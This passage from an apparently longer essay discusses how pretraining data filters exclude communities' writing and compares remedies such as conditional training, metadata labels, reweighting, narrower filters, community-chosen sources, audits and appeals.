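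The model's output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training. The model also did slightly better on a reading test, but its output was less varied. Filtering the documents also reduced toxicity. But filtering to keep out personal information or untidy code damaged the model's general abilities more than any other method the researchers tried.

A model trained this way has still learned from the sentences marked "bad", so it should understand a dialect better than a model that never saw them. But when it writes, the markers act much like a filter. Suppose a community wrote 10% of the sentences, and the classifier marks 28% of its sentences and 10% of all sentences as bad. If the model imitates its training text perfectly, the community's share of what it writes after the "good" marker falls to 8%, the same as its share of a filtered corpus. Detoxify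 makes many mistakes on reclaimed slurs, so much harmless queer slang would be wrongly marked "bad". The main results from Korbak and colleagues include no breakdown by dialect or identity, so the expected benefit for understanding dialects is untested.

A label can also identify a source without rating its quality. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's domain name before its text for the first 90% of training and used plain text for the rest. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way averaged 56.7% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% after ordinary training on the same amount of text. Ordinary training needed 50% more text to reach 56.7%. Training on the 70% of a larger pool that DCLM's classifier rated highest gave 56.0%, so in this experiment labelling worked slightly better than removing more text.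 The corpus had already been filtered once with that classifier, and the researchers trained each model only once.

Replacing the domain names with random strings worked just as well, so the labels only need to show which pages come from the same site, not which sites people respect. Naming only the most common sites and labeling the others "unknown" worked a little less well, which suggests that labels for small sites are useful too.

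Gao and colleagues suspect that the model may learn to prioritise useful sources, but they also suggest that the labels may simply help it organise what it learns. The model's performance does vary with the web address in the prompt. On a test of common sense, it scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when it began with 4chan's. If a model came to associate a community's forum with wrong answers, people who write like the forum's members might get worse answers. Nobody has shown that this happens, and testing it would require comparing the model's answers across dialects with no address given.

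Adding URLs to training documents takes almost no extra work, but the benefits are limited. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) found gains only with longer prompts and no clear benefit from quality scores, whereas *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that detailed quality scores do speed up training. In experiments on artificial data, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels made models worse at inferring hidden properties of a text from a short passage. This could affect a user whose first message is a single line of dialect.

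Labels are also unsuitable for dangerous knowledge and text planted by an attacker. A model trained on labelled instructions for making a weapon still learns them, and a user may be able to extract them. Labelling works much better for rude or badly written text.

### Giving surviving text more weight

Reweighting leaves the filter in place and makes the surviving text count for more. Each document gets the weight:

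1 / P(kept | features)

The features might be a document's subject, language or website, and P(kept | features) is the share of documents with those features that the filter kept. Statisticians have long used this method to correct unrepresentative samples. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026), which applies it to test results, credits it to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson.

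The filter in the earlier example keeps 72,000 of a community's 100,000 documents and 828,000 of the other 900,000. The weights are 1/0.72 ≈ 1.39 for the community's documents and 1/0.92 ≈ 1.09 for the rest. Weighting restores the totals to 100,000 and 900,000, so the community's share rises from 8% back to 10%.

That correction can still leave the wrong mix of text, for example if the community writes about recipes and health and the filter removes mostly the health pages.

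| Subject | Before filtering | Kept | Weighted total, one weight for the community | Weighted total, one weight per subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 60,000 | 58,000 | 80,600 | 60,000 |
| Health | 40,000 | 14,000 | 19,400 | 40,000 |

Applying a single weight to all the community's surviving pages restores its share of the corpus, but most of that share is recipes. If each subject has its own weight, every surviving health page counts 2.86 times. Repeating these pages adds no new advice, so the model still learns nothing from the 26,000 missing pages.

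The calculation also assumes that every removal was a mistake. If 8,000 of the community's 28,000 removed documents were spam, the right weight is 92,000/72,000 ≈ 1.28. Weighting also increases the influence of unwanted documents the filter missed. In C4, a higher weight for African American English would amplify the parodies along with the real conversations.

OpenAI used reweighting on images. According to its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the company filtered sexual and violent pictures out of the training data for its 2022 image generator. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and OpenAI says most of those images didn't break its rules. The filters also reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. When asked for a picture of a chief executive, a test model trained on unfiltered images produced more men than women, while one trained on filtered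 images produced almost only men.

To correct this, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and gave each surviving image the weight:

P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

An image with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. This ratio is proportional to 1/P(kept | features), so the method is the same as before. After reweighting, the frequencies of both words were within 1% of their original levels, though caption words are only a rough measure of what the pictures show. The model also behaved much more like the model trained on unfiltered data.

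OpenAI deliberately kept the classifier weak. A perfect classifier would assign P(kept | image) = 1 to every surviving image, so all the weights would be equal and reweighting would have no effect. The method works only if the features are coarse enough to group surviving images with similar ones that the filter removed.

Weighting documents by the inverse of their probability of being kept cannot restore a source that a filter removes entirely. That probability is 0, so the weight is undefined, and there are no documents left to apply it to. If the features used to estimate the probability record only a document's subject, a developer can instead give more weight to similar pages from other sources. For example, if a filter blocked the only forum where a village's fishermen write, the developer could give more weight to other people's pages about fishing. This would restore the subject but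 not the fishermen's knowledge or way of writing.

Sources that a filter almost removes are also hard to reweight. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which applies such weights to survey data, warns that estimates become unstable when the probability of inclusion is close to zero. The effective sample size, (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights), measures how much information is left after weighting. If 990 documents have a weight of 1 and ten have a weight of 100, the 1,000 documents carry about as much information as 39 equally weighted ones. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) warns that badly chosen weights can also destabilise training. A developer would therefore have to cap the weights, which would only partly restore the worst-affected groups.

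### Narrower filters

OpenAI later relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added specific ones for the worst kinds, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against producing images of women.

A second check can make a text filter narrower. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, wanted to train a model that knew little about biological weapons. A word blocklist flagged documents with at least two suspicious terms, and a classifier then read only those documents. In the last stage of pretraining, the blocklist alone would have removed 9.36% of documents, while both steps together removed 4.96%. The classifier kept nearly half of the documents the blocklist had flagged, and running it took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

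O'Brien and colleagues used the blocklist alone for the first 500 billion of 550 billion tokens, and added the classifier as a second check only for the last 50 billion. EleutherAI's companion post, *Deep Ignorance*, reports slightly lower scores on MMLU's exam questions when they used the blocklist alone throughout, and no notable loss when they added the classifier. EleutherAI concludes that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. But the tests cover general knowledge, common sense and reading, so they would be unlikely to reveal the loss of, for example, farmers' discussions of animal disease.

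The same design could work for websites. A developer could use a blocklist to choose which sites' pages to check, instead of removing every page from the listed sites. The UT1 blocklist matched only 0.73% of pages in RefinedWeb's trial, so a classifier would have few pages to check. This wouldn't work for phishing sites or planted text, because a page can look harmless on its own.

Anthropic researchers also filtered for a narrow subject. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed documents with dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of such knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter cut the model's above-chance accuracy by a third. They found no significant loss on harmless tests at the setting they chose. Stricter settings lowered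 performance most in ordinary chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the target.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, went further and filtered single tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They first used a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into recognisable features, and marked tokens that strongly activated at least two medical features, along with related neighbouring tokens. They then trained a small classifier to reproduce those marks and used it to label the corpus. During training, the new model either received the marked tokens as context without being trained to predict them, or received a blank in their place.

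Filtering tokens did less damage to biology than filtering documents for the same loss of medical ability. It was also far more effective at removing medical ability. At the largest model size, an unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the compute to match the medical performance of a model trained with tokens blanked out, and about 1/30 to match one trained with documents removed. Biology scores still fell slightly, while other subjects were unaffected.

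A toxicity filter of this kind could blank out one reclaimed slur and keep the rest of a conversation, whereas C4's blocklist removes the whole page. But Rathi and Radford tested only medicine, and a classifier that misjudges a dialect would mark the wrong tokens just as it removes the wrong documents. Precision also doesn't help if the target is too broad. The filtered models did very badly on common health questions, and one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". The experiment was meant to produce this result, but it shows what users lose when a developer defines a whole subject as dangerous.

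### Sources chosen by communities

All these methods start from what a crawler happened to collect. The BigScience project, which trained the multilingual model BLOOM, also asked people which sources they wanted. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting collection of 1.6 terabytes in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Participants selected and documented the sources for 62% of it, and the rest came from a filtered web crawl.

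The organisers held workshops with groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages, and LatinX in AI. The workshops produced a catalogue of 252 sources. Participants also proposed websites to widen the geographical range of the English, Spanish and Chinese text. These websites and the homepages in the catalogue came to 614 domains, but only 147 of them reached the corpus as separate collections.

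| Step | Domains left |
|---|---|
| Proposed or listed in the catalogue | 614 |
| Found in Common Crawl's archives | 566 |
| With web pages that yielded text | 539 |
| After cleaning, removing overlaps and dropping domains under 2 megabytes | 147 |

The project took the pages from Common Crawl instead of fetching them itself, so it missed any pages that archive lacked. The size rule then undermined the list's purpose. The median document in the corpus has 1,129 bytes, so a site needed about 1,800 documents of that length to be kept. Laurençon and colleagues don't report how many of the 392 domains lost in the last step were too small. A developer who asks a community for sources could exempt those sources from such a rule, or combine small sites into one collection.

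Native speakers also set the cutoffs for filtering the web crawl in 13 languages. They wrote the word lists to catch pornographic spam rather than mentions of sexuality in general, and the organisers asked them to avoid wrongful removals even if some spam got through. The filters removed between 5.2% of documents (Basque) and 48.8% (Bengali), but these rates don't show how many removals were mistakes.

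Participation doesn't create text that nobody has published or digitised. Despite Masakhane's involvement, languages from the African region made up 0.4 gigabytes, or about 0.03% of the corpus. The work also took a project with more than a thousand participants about a year. Common Crawl's more recent work with volunteers and native speakers is smaller and easier to maintain. In both cases, the volunteers decide what represents everyone else who speaks the language.

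### Audits and appeals

Developers can correct collateral exclusion only if someone has measured it. Stranisci and colleagues recommend publishing word lists together with figures on how often the lists flag text about different groups. These figures need a clear baseline, including the number of documents and websites before filtering.

Reviewers also have to read a random sample of the removed text. If they read 400 removed documents and find 30% of them acceptable, the true share is probably between about 25% and 35%. The sample has to come from the real corpus. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier that did best on documents written by a language model did not improve the filter for real pretraining text when researchers added it.

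For website blocklists, reviewers should sample sites as well as pages, since RefinedWeb's hand check covered only the addresses with the most matches. If a list blocks 100 large sites and 9,900 small ones, reviewers could check all the large ones and a random 100 of the small ones. If five of the sampled small sites are harmless, the list probably blocks around 500 harmless small sites, though the true number could be from about 160 to 1,100.

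A sample's precision depends mainly on its size and hardly at all on the length of the list, so checking a sample takes little work even for a list of 4.6 million addresses. But if 300 randomly chosen entries contained no mistakes, up to 1% of the list, or 46,000 sites, could still be wrong.

Appeals could reveal individual mistakes that a sample misses. A site's owner would need a way to look up its status, a reason for the exclusion, and a person to review the complaint. This is fairly simple for a public list such as UT1, but much harder for a popularity threshold or a quality classifier, neither of which produces a list of excluded sites. Spammers would appeal too, so reviewers would have to check the site itself. A successful appeal would come too late for models already trained, but it could restore the site to the training data for the next model.

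### Who the authors are, and whether they want to be included

An auditor can't publish removal rates by group without knowing who belongs to each group. Guessing from people's writing can produce a list of accounts whose owners are probably Black, gay or autistic. If the list leaked, it could harm the people on it, even where the guesses were wrong. The guesses are also often poor, as the dialect labels in C4 were.

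Auditors can often avoid inferring authors' group membership by running filters over text whose authors have described themselves, such as tweets by people who reported their race in a survey. They can also use collections like *SLAyiNG* to test how a filter treats a community's language without identifying anyone on the open web. Volunteers may not write like the rest of their group, so the results could be less representative. If an auditor must infer group membership, it is safer to publish only totals, leave out very small groups and delete the individual labels.

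A more basic objection is that some communities may not want developers to use their writing at all. A company could profit from a dialect without paying its speakers, or use a fluent model to imitate them in advertisements. Members of a support forum may have written only for one another. Stranisci and colleagues argue that data collection and ownership should follow the principles of data sovereignty, developed largely by Indigenous peoples, under which a community controls data about itself. They also want developers to consult affected groups about how the corpus represents them.

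The objection is a strong argument against collecting more text without permission, but it doesn't justify careless filters. Developers who filter out a forum because of its dialect haven't asked its members what they want, and the corpus still contains what outsiders write about them. Language models can still affect the members if an employer or a moderator uses one to judge what they write. Some members may therefore want their text included so that models understand them, though others may still refuse.

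A developer can correct errors in the filter while honouring opt-outs, and can ask before seeking out text that a crawler wouldn't have found. It is still unclear who can answer on a community's behalf, since a forum's operator, its most active members and the people who left years ago may all disagree. Laurençon and colleagues describe how BigScience addressed part of this problem with a release plan that takes account of each source's licence and governance needs. Anyone who wants access to the released part of the corpus must first accept the project's ethical charter.
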